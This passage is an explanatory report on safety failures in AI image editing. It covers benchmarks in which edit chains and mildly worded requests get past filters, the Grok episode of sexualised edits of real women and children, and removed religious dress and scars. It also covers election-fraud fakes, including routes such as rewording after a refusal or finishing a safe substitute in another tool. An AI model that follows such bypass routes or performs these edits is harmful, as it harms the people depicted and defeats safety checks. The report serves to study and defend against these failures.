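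According to Google Cloud's developer documentation, the model may decline an unsafe request, or a safety filter may block either the prompt or the finished response. If the model declines, it usually returns text saying it can't generate unsafe images, and the software reports a normal stop. If a filter blocks the picture, the developer receives a specific safety code. Anyone counting only these codes would miss the model's refusals.

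Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* says that when a filter blocks a response, it also clears the content and gives the model no feedback. In a chain of edits, the model therefore handles the next request with no record of the block, unless the developer's program keeps one and passes it on.

There is even less public information about Grok. xAI's developer page *Image Overview*, last updated in May 2026, explains how to edit one picture or combine up to three. Its only statement on safety is that images are "subject to content policy review". It doesn't specify whether the review covers the input, the output or both.

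In January 2026, xAI announced a more specific restriction. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the company had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, for both paying and non-paying users. A per-step check can apply much of this rule because the clothing is visible in the output. It is harder to tell whether the person is real, especially after several rounds of editing have made a photograph look generated.

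### A harmless instruction on a harmful picture

Late in an edit chain, the risk often lies in the picture rather than the new instruction. The user has already made the important changes and now wants a tighter crop or better contrast. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how editors respond to a risky picture paired with a harmless instruction in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, though they used single edits rather than chains.

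Their benchmark, EditSafetyBench, uses 660 images from 11 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, deception and politics. Half of the images are safe and half are unsafe, and each group is half human-made and half AI-generated. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers ran a larger collection through OpenAI's moderation model, which scores how harmful an image appears. They chose the lowest-scoring safe images and the highest-scoring unsafe ones in each category.

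The paper paired every image with the same nine instructions, for a total of 5,940 pairs. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Three would reduce the risk, for example by blurring sensitive details. Three asked the editor to make the picture more harmful, and the paper withholds their wording. Because safe and unsafe images got the same instructions, any difference in how an editor treated them had to come from the images.

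The team ran all the pairs on four systems: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the original Nano Banana), OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, Alibaba's Qwen image editor through its online service, and an open version of the Qwen model on their own computers. For the first two, which the paper calls Gemini and GPT, the table gives the share of edits allowed. The last column gives the moderation model's average score for the image and instruction together.

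| Image | Instruction | Gemini allowed | GPT allowed | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 89.4% | 93.2% | 0.013 |
| Safe | Risk-reducing | 88.8% | 92.8% | 0.017 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 13.1% | 18.5% | 0.113 |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 75.8% | 77.6% | 0.195 |
| Unsafe | Risk-reducing | 79.8% | 79.5% | 0.219 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 12.7% | 18.3% | 0.321 |

Gemini refused 87.1% of edits with unsafe instructions, and GPT refused 81.6%. When the image was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, they refused only 24.2% and 22.4%. When the instruction was unsafe, refusal rates for safe and unsafe images differed by only 0.4 percentage points for Gemini and 0.2 for GPT. Yet the moderation model rated an unsafe image with a neutral instruction as more harmful, on average, than a safe image with an unsafe instruction.

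Both systems also refused about a fifth of requests to blur or obscure something in an unsafe image. Users trying to make an image less harmful therefore succeeded only slightly more often than those asking for better contrast.

Whether GPT refuses an unsafe instruction may depend partly on particular words. It refused every edit with one unsafe instruction but allowed 33% of the edits with another, although the moderation model gave both instructions the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that certain keywords trigger refusals. If so, a chain of mildly worded edits would avoid much of the text check without special effort by the user.

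The Qwen results were different. The copy on the researchers' own computers blocked nothing, while the online service blocked 7.2% of edits with unsafe wording and 12.0% of neutral edits to unsafe images. The service's filter seems to respond mainly to the picture. It blocked only about 12% of edits to unsafe images and about 2% of edits to safe ones, whether the wording was neutral or unsafe. Yang and colleagues instead interpret the results as basic filtering of the text.

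These results suggest that Gemini and GPT's strongest check, the one on the instruction, is the least useful in an edit chain. By the tenth edit, the picture may contain everything the policy forbids, while the instruction resembles the neutral ones in the benchmark. The share of edits that Gemini and GPT allowed also differed by less than two percentage points between AI-generated and human-made images, so they would probably treat a picture from an earlier round like any other upload.

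Checking the image and instruction together won't automatically fix this. Unsafe images received an average moderation score of 0.326 alone, but only 0.195 when paired with a neutral instruction. The test used a September 2024 version of the moderation model, and newer systems may combine the two better. The result still matters to developers building their own editing apps, because OpenAI's *Moderation* guide offers them a model of this kind for classifying separate pieces of text and images. They might do better to score the image both alone and with the instruction.

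Sexual content was the main exception. In this category, GPT allowed 60.4% of all edits to safe images but only 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones, while Gemini allowed 65.2% and 24.4%. Even Qwen's online service blocked 61.9% of edits to unsafe sexual images. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the long history of nudity-detection software. The result shows that editors can take account of the input picture when a reliable detector exists. It is weaker evidence about sexualised pictures of real people that don't show nudity, which the benchmark doesn't test separately.

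For other subjects, the picture hardly affected GPT's decisions. GPT allowed 68.1% of edits to unsafe hate images, slightly more than the 65.9% it allowed for safe ones. It also allowed 70.4% of edits to unsafe political images, while Gemini allowed 34.8%. These percentages cover all nine instructions, including the three unsafe ones that GPT usually refused. If GPT had reacted only to the wording, it would have allowed about 73%, so its decisions on political images came almost entirely from the text.

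Some of those decisions may have been correct. The benchmark's categories come from a 2022 OpenAI content policy, and its political category includes politicians, ballot boxes and protests. Current policies don't forbid brightening an ordinary photograph of a protest. Yang and colleagues say the right response to a neutral edit of an unsafe image is debatable, because the harmful content already exists and the edit may add nothing to it. The refusal rates of 24.2% and 22.4% therefore don't mean the systems failed in the other three-quarters of cases.

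In an edit chain, that defence is weaker. The harmful content may exist only because the same service produced it in earlier rounds, and a neutral final edit can make it more convincing. But a check that receives only the current picture and instruction can't tell this case from one where a journalist is cropping a news photograph.

A second test shows that the picture had some influence on refusals. When the researchers used 200 everyday images unrelated to the risk categories, Gemini's refusals of harmless edits fell from 14.0% to 3.6%, and GPT's from 11.5% to 0.7%. Part of the fall is due to a different mix of cases, because the original figures also include risk-reducing edits to unsafe images. But the models still refused edits to safe images from the main set more often than edits to the everyday images, presumably because the main-set images had subjects that resembled forbidden ones.

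EditSafetyBench records whether a model allowed an edit, not what the edit produced, so some allowed edits may have produced acceptable pictures. Its nine fixed instructions don't cover everything users ask for. It tests only single edits, whereas UniSAFE, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, includes chains. Both commercial models tested are older than the current ones, and OpenAI lists its combined analysis of image and instruction only for Images 2.5, so the benchmark doesn't show whether that safeguard solves the problem. Repeating the test on newer models would be cheap, since running all 5,940 pairs cost $232 on Gemini and $65 on GPT.

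## Does editing in small steps produce more forbidden images than asking at once?

In the best-controlled test so far, editing in steps produced forbidden images somewhat more often than a direct request in two commercial models, but less often in all eight open models, which anyone can download and run. *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the first measurement, which dates from 2024. In that test, stepwise editing got past the safeguards of four commercial services over 60% of the time, compared with 14% for other methods.

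Researchers have to request the same forbidden image in different ways to isolate the effect of editing in small steps. Lee and colleagues did this in March 2026 with UniSAFE.

### The same forbidden image by different routes

UniSAFE provides several routes to each target scene, a design its creators call shared targets. Lee and colleagues first collected short names for things that make an image break a policy, 20 for each of 15 kinds of violation. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each name into descriptions of complete scenes, then wrote several routes to every scene. Two experts reviewed each set of routes, and a third settled disagreements. The final collection has 781 target scenes in seven categories: violence, sexual content, hate, illicit or dangerous activity, forgery and manipulation, legal rights, and disturbing content.

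Three of the routes matter here. A direct request is a text prompt that describes the whole scene. A single edit uses one instruction to turn a harmless picture into the target. In the four-turn task, the model generates its own harmless source picture from text and then edits it three times.

A harmless equivalent would be a target picture of a green living room with a bookshelf and a sofa. The direct request would be for that exact room. The single edit might add the sofa to a green room that already has a bookshelf, while the four-turn task would start from a bare room. All three have the same target, so an easier target can't explain a difference in success.

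### How the judges reached a verdict

Three AI models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) each judged whether an image broke the rules and how severely. A refusal scored 0, a harmless image 1, a moderate violation 2 and a serious violation 3. Lee and colleagues averaged the three judges' scores and gave each of the seven categories equal weight.

Three people also rated a subset of the outputs, including up to 1,650 images from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen-Image. The correlation between their ratings and the judges' was 0.962, where 1 would be perfect. That figure is based on 20 averages, one for each combination of model and task, and some of the tasks produced text instead of images. It shows that the judges rank models and tasks much as people do, but not how often a judge and a person agree about a particular image.

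The judges also differed widely in strictness. For four-turn chains in the open model OmniGen2, Gemini 2.5 Pro found violations in 6.7% of cases and GPT-5 Nano in 29.4%. The differences between routes are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves.

### Higher in the commercial models, lower in the open ones

The table shows the violation rate for every model that Lee and colleagues tested on all three routes. The violation rate is the share of cases that ended in an image judged to break the rules.

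| Model | Direct request | Single edit | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (commercial) | 26.4% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 (commercial) | 44.0% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | 60.2% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | 53.9% |
| UniLIP | 60.5% | 36.2% | 46.7% |
| UniPic 2.0 | 65.3% | 54.9% | 42.7% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6% | 45.5% | 36.0% |
| SEED-X | 57.8% | 44.4% | 23.0% |
| Nexus-Gen | 42.6% | 40.2% | 19.4% |
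| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 17.4% |

The rate was 4.9 percentage points higher with the four-turn chain than with the direct request for GPT-5, and 9.9 points higher for Gemini 2.5. All three judges found an increase for both models. On a rough calculation that treats the two sets of results as separate samples, GPT-5's increase is about twice the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) and Gemini's is nearly four times.

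Most of the rise came after one edit. The single-edit rate was 2.6 points above the direct rate for GPT-5 and 7.6 points above it for Gemini. Four turns added only 2.3 points over a single edit in each model, which is about one standard error and could easily be chance. With GPT-5 Nano as the judge, the four-turn rate was slightly lower than the single-edit rate in both models.

UniSAFE therefore provides fairly good evidence that these two services were easier to misuse through editing than through direct generation, but little evidence that several edits were worse than one. GPT-5's highest violation rate, 34.8%, came from combining two harmless pictures in a single request rather than from a chain of edits.

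The human ratings moved in the same directions. Average severity rose from 0.92 for direct requests to 1.03 for four turns in GPT-5, and from 1.42 to 1.77 in Gemini 2.5, but fell from 2.14 to 1.87 in Qwen-Image. The GPT-5 and Gemini figures are harder to interpret because a refusal scores 0 and a harmless picture scores 1, so a model's average can rise with no increase in harm if it draws harmless pictures instead of refusing.

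### Steps, wording or skill?

The direct requests in UniSAFE describe the forbidden scene in full. Lee and colleagues wrote the multi-step editing requests so that each part would look harmless by itself, which makes their wording milder. Because the two kinds of request differ in both wording and number of steps, readers can't tell from the published rates how much each one affects the results.

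The wording of the instructions may matter more than splitting the request into steps. Yang and colleagues found that commercial editors refused edits mainly because of the instruction, even when the picture was unsafe. In UniSAFE, the single edit is the closest match to a mildly worded request made all at once, and it accounts for about three-quarters of Gemini's rise and half of GPT-5's. To settle the question, researchers would need to add chains of openly worded edits and direct requests worded as mildly as the existing edits.

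The distinction between mild wording and small steps hardly matters to a user trying to get a forbidden picture, since splitting up the request allows each part to be mild. It matters more to the service, because if mild wording is the main problem, a better check on the finished picture could catch many of these images without tracking earlier edits.

Some of Gemini 2.5's extra violations may also have come from drawing the scene more accurately when it edited in steps, rather than from any difference in how well its safeguards worked. In *EdiVal-Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked image-editing models to make several harmless changes to a photograph, either one at a time or all in one instruction. Nano Banana, which UniSAFE tested as Gemini 2.5, was more successful when it made the changes one at a time.

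Gemini's editing rates may also be slightly too high because Lee and colleagues used Nano Banana to make the harmless starting pictures and discarded cases where it refused. This removed some cases that Gemini would have blocked at the start, but not necessarily those that GPT-5 would have blocked.

### Why the rate fell in the open models

The open models never refused a request, so users had no filter to get around and nothing to gain from milder wording. This explains why editing in small steps didn't raise the violation rate, but not why the average rate fell from 60.2% for direct requests to 47.3% for a single edit and 37.4% for four turns.

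Lee and colleagues suspect that open models often misinterpret complicated requests and produce arbitrary images, which are usually harmless. UniSAFE didn't record whether each edit had worked, so it can't test this explanation directly. But if it is right, the same models should also do poorly on chains of innocent edits.

Chen and colleagues tested this kind of chain on 572 real photographs, making three edits to each. The edits included adding an object, changing a colour and replacing the words on a sign. An object detector and a vision model checked whether each edit had happened. Their results matched people's judgments 81.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 85.5% of the time.

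| Editor | First edit done | All three edits done |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 73.1% | 38.4% |
| Nano Banana | 70.7% | 35.4% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 72.9% | 22.6% |
| OmniGen | 54.7% | 10.7% |

Qwen-Image-Edit did as well as the commercial editors on the first edit but completed far fewer chains. Chen and colleagues think this is because developers train many editors on real photographs, not on the editors' own output, so small flaws in each result make the next edit harder. Qwen-Image-Edit did better when it received all three changes in one instruction, while Nano Banana did worse. OmniGen, the predecessor of OmniGen2, completed only about one chain in ten.

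These results support the idea that weak models fail to carry out the edits. The completion rate for harmless chains doesn't exactly match the violation rate, though, because a chain can end in a forbidden picture even if one of its edits fails. Gemini's violation rate over four turns was 53.9%, well above the 35.4% of harmless chains that Nano Banana completed. Many of the harmless edits were also difficult in ways that may not matter in UniSAFE, such as moving an object to a particular place or changing the number of bears.

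Evidence on Qwen is mixed. *Omni IIE Bench* (2026) found that every editor it tested got worse over several rounds, but Qwen-Image-Edit remained relatively strong. In UniSAFE, Qwen's rate fell only from 57.4% for a single edit to 53.9% for four turns. The rate for direct requests was higher, at 73.1%, but the difference is partly due to a change of model, because UniSAFE used Qwen-Image to generate pictures and the separate Qwen-Image-Edit to edit them.

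BAGEL and UniLIP are exceptions to the general decline. Both produced forbidden images more often over four turns than after a single edit, although less often than with a direct request. BAGEL's four-turn rate of 60.2% was the highest of all ten models. If an open model can follow a series of instructions, spreading a request over more turns does little to prevent forbidden images.

When chains in the open models did reach forbidden content, the pictures were no milder than those from direct requests. This follows from UniSAFE's published averages. Since these models never refused, every harmless picture scored 1 and every violating picture scored 2 or 3. The average severity of the violating pictures is therefore

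1 + (average rating − 1) / violation rate.

For direct requests to Qwen-Image, this gives 1 + (2.18 − 1) / 0.731, or about 2.6. Across the eight open models, the result is 2.5 to 2.6 for direct requests and 2.6 to 2.7 for four turns. The failed chains seem to have missed the forbidden content entirely, since half-finished versions would probably have lowered the severity. This calculation doesn't work for the commercial models because they sometimes refused.

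Better training could remove the protection that failed edits provide. In *Edit-R2*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL on whole editing sessions and improved its instruction-following score by 18% on one kind of task and 8% on another. The training included a step in which the model restates what the user wants, based on the whole session, before making the next edit. But long chains remain difficult. *AnchorEdit* (2026) reports that three editors, including its own, succeeded about 62% of the time at the fourth edit in a test of five successive edits, and 45 to 57% of the time at the fifth.

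If an open model became perfectly reliable at editing, its four-turn rate would probably approach its rate for direct requests. Users would gain few new options, because they can already ask for the forbidden picture outright. The main reason to edit in an unfiltered model is to alter a particular picture, such as a photograph of someone the user knows.

### What fixed chains of four turns leave out

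Lee and colleagues wrote every instruction in advance, so nobody changed the next edit after seeing a picture or tried a different request after a refusal. A persistent user can do both, so the rates for commercial models probably understate how often such a user could have obtained a forbidden picture. The rates also don't show how often ordinary editing produces forbidden pictures, since every chain in UniSAFE aimed at a forbidden target.

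UniSAFE's chains are also short, ending after three edits, before image drift becomes severe in most editors. Each additional edit gives the safeguards another chance to fail, but also gives the model another chance to ruin the picture. UniSAFE tests only one chain length, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

In the four-turn task, the judges saw all four pictures but were told to base their verdict on the last one, so a chain counted as harmless if the third picture broke the rules and the fourth didn't. This approach suits final-image rules better than difference rules.

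UniSAFE's rules also differ from the companies' own policies. Its categories include horror imagery and the unauthorised use of copyrighted characters, so a violation isn't always a serious harm. The human raters were told to ignore educational or humorous justifications, whereas Google may allow exceptions for education and art. GPT-5's 31.3% violation rate therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI would have wanted to block every image counted as a violation.

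### Evidence from newer models

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 date from 2025, and no published study appears to have repeated UniSAFE's comparison on the image models of late 2026. The tests OpenAI reported for Images 2.5 include no results for edit chains. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on the risks of realistic AI images, argues that security tests should cover series of edits instead of isolated prompts.

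The closest results on newer models concern sets of pictures. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, asked five models to draw stories of two to five pictures, each story within one conversation. The researchers designed each picture to look ordinary on its own, while the series conveyed a hateful message. They prepared 330 versions of 55 stories and ran each version three times on every model. If a model refused to draw a picture, they repeated the request once.

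The models produced a full set of pictures in 4,717 of 4,950 attempts, and human annotators judged whether each set conveyed the intended message. Every model succeeded in more than 80% of its completed sets, and GPT Image 2 succeeded in 99.0%. GPT Image 2 and Gemini 3.1 Image succeeded more often than their predecessors, which Leng and colleagues attribute partly to improvements that ordinary users want, such as following instructions more closely and keeping characters consistent.

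This isn't a replication of UniSAFE, because the message comes from the pictures together, so the last one may be acceptable on its own, and the main experiment doesn't compare the stories with a direct request for one hateful image. The high rates therefore can't show that steps helped. They do fit the idea that more capable models complete harmful series more often. Four of the five models are newer than those in UniSAFE, which also tested the fifth, Nano Banana.

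Neither study measures what happens when a user starts with a photograph of a real person and edits it over several rounds. Every four-turn chain in UniSAFE starts from a picture the model generated. A service that recognises uploaded photographs of real people might block more of these edits than UniSAFE's results suggest, while one that relies on checks at each step might block fewer.

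## What harm has AI image editing done to the people shown?

In the largest documented case, the chatbot Grok posted millions of sexualised pictures on the social network X within a few days around New Year 2026, many of them altered photographs of real women and children. Most of the reported requests were direct, so the case is better evidence of a missing rule or check than of policy drift. AI edits without nudity have also harmed people, for example by removing a headscarf, faking a pregnancy or smoothing away a skin condition. Those harms are hard to recognise without the source image.

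### Grok on X, December 2025 to January 2026

Users on X could reply to someone else's photograph with a request to Grok's public account, which would post the altered picture in the same thread. Users had been asking Grok to undress women since at least May 2025. On 29 December, X introduced a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent. Two days later Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owns X, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

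Requests to Grok soared after Musk's post. In their New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before the post. Users often asked Grok to take the clothes off women or children in real photographs, or to put them in bikinis or sexual poses. Some of the women were influencers, musicians or actresses, and others were apparently ordinary X users.

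X restricted the feature in two stages. On 9 January (8 January according to Conger and colleagues), it limited Grok's image-making on X to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but anyone willing to pay could still make them. On 14 January, after governments in several countries had opened investigations, X announced that nobody could use the Grok account to edit real people into revealing clothing.

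The second restriction partly worked. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored later requests for bikini pictures on X but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restriction didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

### 1.8 million images or 3 million?

The New York Times team and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, both estimated how many of the pictures were sexualised.

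| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 days from 29 December | 9 days from 31 December |
| Images Grok posted | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000 posted from 1 to 7 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women, men or children | Sexualised images of women |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated number | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million |

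The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in a sample of 20,000, which scales up to 3,002,712 on the whole of X. Of those sexualised images, 101 appeared to show children, which scales up to 23,338.

With a random sample this large, chance alone would shift the 65% by less than one percentage point in either direction. The estimate for children is much less precise because it comes from only 101 pictures. Allowing for chance alone, it ranges from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds uncertainty.

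Errors in classifying the images could affect the results more than random sampling error. CCDH labels the analysis AI-assisted in its table, while a spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed". Both may be accurate if people checked the software's results. The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, then reviewed a selection by hand.

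The totals of 3.0 million and 1.8 million differ mainly because the groups counted different things. CCDH's estimate for women alone was almost two million, according to The Independent. That is close to the Times figure, though the two teams used different methods.

Neither number is a count of victims. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH didn't look at users' prompts, so its estimate includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures that Grok made from text alone. The Times also ran its models only on the finished pictures.

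Even with the prompts, researchers couldn't have determined who had consented. They would also have needed to trace each picture to its source image, identify the person in it and find out whether that person had agreed. CCDH's definition covers any realistic picture of a person in swimwear or underwear, so it could include a picture of a user in a bikini that the user had requested, as Musk apparently did. Both estimates also exclude images made privately in the app.

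### Why the Grok case is mostly not policy drift

In the requests journalists described, users usually asked outright for the forbidden change. On 2 January, Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to have Grok put women in bikinis. A per-step check would have had nearly all the evidence it needed to stop such an edit, because the input showed a clothed person, the output showed the same person wearing far less, and the instruction asked for that change.

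It is harder to tell whether X lacked a rule or failed to enforce one. X declared "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity, but a bikini picture isn't a nude, and only the announcement of 14 January explicitly addressed revealing clothing. The leotard images that followed show the weakness of defining a rule by the garment. The harm is sexualising someone without their consent, which a user can do with many kinds of clothing.

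Some of the pictures may still have come from edit chains, but neither estimate shows how many, because neither separates first edits from follow-up requests on Grok's own outputs. The public threads could also have allowed an unusual kind of chain, in which one user asks for a picture and a stranger replies with a further request. A service that reviewed only the second user's history would miss the first edit.

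Users have little reason to work in small steps as long as direct requests succeed. If a service starts to block direct requests, some users may try a series of milder ones, so a drop in direct requests would be weak evidence that the harm had stopped.

### Edits that remove religious dress

The January restriction did not address head coverings. On 1 October 2026, the Guardian published a test in which its reporter Johana Bhuiyan asked four AI assistants to remove a woman's hijab from a picture. According to *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post about the test, ChatGPT and Grok complied at once. Gemini refused, citing the lack of consent, but complied when Bhuiyan reworded the request. Anthropic's Claude, which doesn't edit images, said it wouldn't make the change even if it could.

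ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. Gemini removed the habit, and removed the turban after the request was reworded. But when Bhuiyan asked ChatGPT and Grok to remove a woman's dress, both refused. ChatGPT's stated reason was that removing a hijab changes a head covering, whereas removing a dress would expose the body. But later in the exchange, it wrote that uncovering the hair of someone who wears a hijab can be a serious violation of privacy or religious practice.

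Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes the pictures as simulated portraits, so the test exposed no real person. The test was also too small to show how often these tools would comply in general. Each result came from a single edit. Gemini's answer changed on a second attempt, which used the same picture because the refusal had produced no new image to edit.

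A nudity filter would not normally flag an edit that uncovers a woman's hair, because the result is an ordinary portrait. The problem is that the edit removes the covering she had chosen to wear in the source image.

The same kind of edit has affected a real person. In September 2026, the French deputy Aly Diouara posted a photograph of a young woman in a hijab crossing a street. The next day Julien Odoul, a deputy for the National Rally, posted a version in which her hair was uncovered and she wore a sleeveless top and trousers. The National Rally has campaigned to ban the headscarf in public places. The woman was not a public figure and had played no part in the argument.

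Odoul said in his caption that AI had made the picture, so nobody who read it would have mistaken the picture for a real photograph. The woman still lost control over how millions of strangers might see her. Neither a label nor a rule that bans only deception would protect her from that. The finished picture doesn't show whether the changes came from one request or several.

Users had already targeted religious and cultural dress during the Grok episode. WIRED reviewed 500 images that Grok made between 6 and 9 January, and in about 5% of them users had Grok remove such clothing from women or add it, according to SmarterArticles. That is about 25 images, too few to estimate how common these edits were among the millions Grok posted, but enough to show that users sometimes combined sexualisation with an attack on religion or culture.

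### Altered photographs of celebrities

*Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots* (Harrison Dupré, November 2026) describes accounts on X that post doctored paparazzi photographs of celebrities. The edits make people look dangerously thin or much heavier, give women false pregnancies, or replace a partner with a stranger to suggest an affair. The captions invent stories of illness, heartbreak or drug use. In one case, someone added a cigarette to a photograph of a celebrity's 14-year-old child.

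These fakes are convincing because most of each picture is real. The street, the light and the clothes come from an actual photograph, and the editor has to generate only the false part.

On 2 November, one account posted pictures of the singer Miley Cyrus looking unhealthily thin. A week later it posted pictures of her looking several sizes larger and asked how her body had changed so fast. The second set was made from a photograph of the writer and actress Lena Dunham, with Cyrus's face in place of hers. Comparing the result with earlier photographs of Cyrus might suggest that someone had altered her body, but only the source image would show that the body was Dunham's.

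The likely motive is money, since the accounts tend to be verified and X pays verified accounts when their posts spread widely. Many of the accounts also comment on one another's pictures, which Harrison Dupré sees as a possible sign of coordination.

Harrison Dupré doesn't say how many edits went into each picture. Some contain more than one change, such as a thinner body and a cigarette in place of a water bottle, which a user could request together or one after the other. The two sets of Cyrus pictures started from different photographs, so they aren't an edit chain, but together they create a false story about her health that neither set creates alone. A check on one chain at a time would miss this.

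If the editing was done in Grok or ChatGPT, the existing rules on false light and likeness would cover some of this. But a nudity or gore filter would allow nearly all of these pictures.

### Skin conditions and scars

An edit can also harm someone whose appearance nobody meant to change. Rhiannon Morgan, a 30-year-old from Bridgend in Wales, has a rare genetic condition that makes her skin grow too quickly and blister. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that her photograph appeared in a workplace newsletter with her skin smoothed and the redness and hard skin on her hands removed. Someone had reportedly used AI only to rearrange the newsletter's pictures.

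The cause is unconfirmed. The design company Canva said it doesn't automatically retouch photos and was looking into the case. The number of edits is also unclear. The result resembles image drift, since an editor that redraws a whole picture may replace unusual skin with the smoother skin more common in its training data. He and colleagues saw the same kind of error when an editor beautified a face after an unrelated instruction. But image drift is only a guess in Morgan's case, and a retouching tool that someone turned on by mistake could have had the same effect.

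If image drift did cause the change, a service could not have detected the problem from the instructions it was given. Morgan recognised the change because she knew what her own skin looked like, but someone who had never met her would have seen a normal workplace photograph.

In a separate test, BBC Wales gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences, such as scars or skin conditions, and explicitly asked them to make the person look normal. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences from the first photograph and left clothing and hair unchanged. Claude and Meta AI refused. On a second photograph, Gemini also refused, while ChatGPT and Grok complied again.

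These were single, direct requests, so they are not evidence of drift, but they show that some tools treated "normal" as an instruction to erase a visible difference. The campaigner Katie Piper, who has had hundreds of operations since an acid attack in 2008, criticised a similar edit after someone uploaded her photograph to Grok and asked it to fix her face.

A service can't ban these edits outright, because some people with scars or skin conditions may want to retouch their own portraits. An edit that someone requests for their own portrait can be insulting when a stranger requests it. A per-step check can't distinguish these cases without information about who is asking and whose face is shown.

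### False evidence of election fraud

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested whether AI tools would make false evidence about American elections. Its first study ran from February to August 2026, before the November midterms. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote it, explained the design in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). The team took falsehoods that return at every election, such as claims of rigged voting machines and stuffed ballot boxes, and asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for pictures and other media that would seem to support them.

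Most chatbots declined at that point, but Grok wrote the prompts, which the team then used in the image, video and audio tools. Every tool produced some deceptive material, and much of it was convincing. The results included a picture of an invented person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a depiction of a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive.

In the text half of the study, by contrast, six chatbots rejected false claims about elections even when questioned repeatedly. The companies had evidently trained their systems to dispute conspiracy theories in text but had not taken the same care with images.

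In October, Ahmed and Doyle repeated the spring tests on six image generators in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (2026). They found real safety improvements at only one company. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that two others had made convincing fakes easier to create and the rest had changed little.

Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that OpenAI improved. ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring, but in October it consistently answered the same prompts with cartoons. Meta AI, by contrast, made a picture of a false executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. Gemini's pictures looked more realistic than before and no longer carried a visible watermark, although they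 still had an invisible one.

OpenAI's improvement may not extend to pictures of candidates. On 28 October, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center's prompts mostly concerned fraud and voting procedures, so both findings can be correct. A model may have learned to draw ballot fraud as a cartoon and still make realistic fake pictures of politicians.

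The 80% is also far higher than the 0.35% of political prompts that ended with an unsafe picture shown to the user in OpenAI's own tests of Images 2.5. The two rates measure different things. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the media, counted pictures that supported a falsehood, while OpenAI counted pictures that broke its policy, using its own prompts and grading. Even so, the gap is large enough that a reader who wants to know how well real candidates are protected shouldn't rely on OpenAI's figure alone.

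### Two steps, two checks, one false picture

Most of the Brennan Center's tests used a single request without a source photograph, so they concern image generation more than editing. Two cases involved a second step and are the closest this evidence comes to policy drift.

In one case, a tool made most of the requested scene but replaced the detail that would have suggested a crime with something innocent. The researchers took the picture to another company's tool, which added the missing detail when they asked. The first tool's picture was acceptable, and the second tool received only that ordinary-looking picture and a request for a small change, with no record of what the first had replaced.

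The other case involved two versions of ChatGPT. The slower one refused to make a false government document but offered one labeled as fictional. The faster one then removed the label on request. In the October test, the faster version drew a cartoon and the slower one refused outright, so OpenAI appears to have closed this gap.

In both cases, the safeguard produced the picture used for the next edit. This is a drawback of the approach OpenAI describes for its image models, which turn harmful requests into safe pictures. The safe picture may be one small edit away from the forbidden one, whereas a refusal gives the user no new picture to edit. Ahmed concludes that refusing outright may sometimes be better.

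A cartoon is probably a safer substitute than a realistic picture with one detail missing, because the user would have to ask for the whole scene to become realistic, which is easier to detect than a request to add the missing detail. The October test doesn't show whether further edits could turn the cartoons into realistic pictures.

The harm from these election fakes is also less direct than in the other cases. Many of the people in them don't exist. But Norden told Hendrix that tools sometimes added real officials to a scene without being asked, which could link a real person to a crime that never happened. He also said that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation. The tests measured what the tools would make, not how many voters saw such pictures or whether anyone was threatened because of one.

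### What the people shown describe

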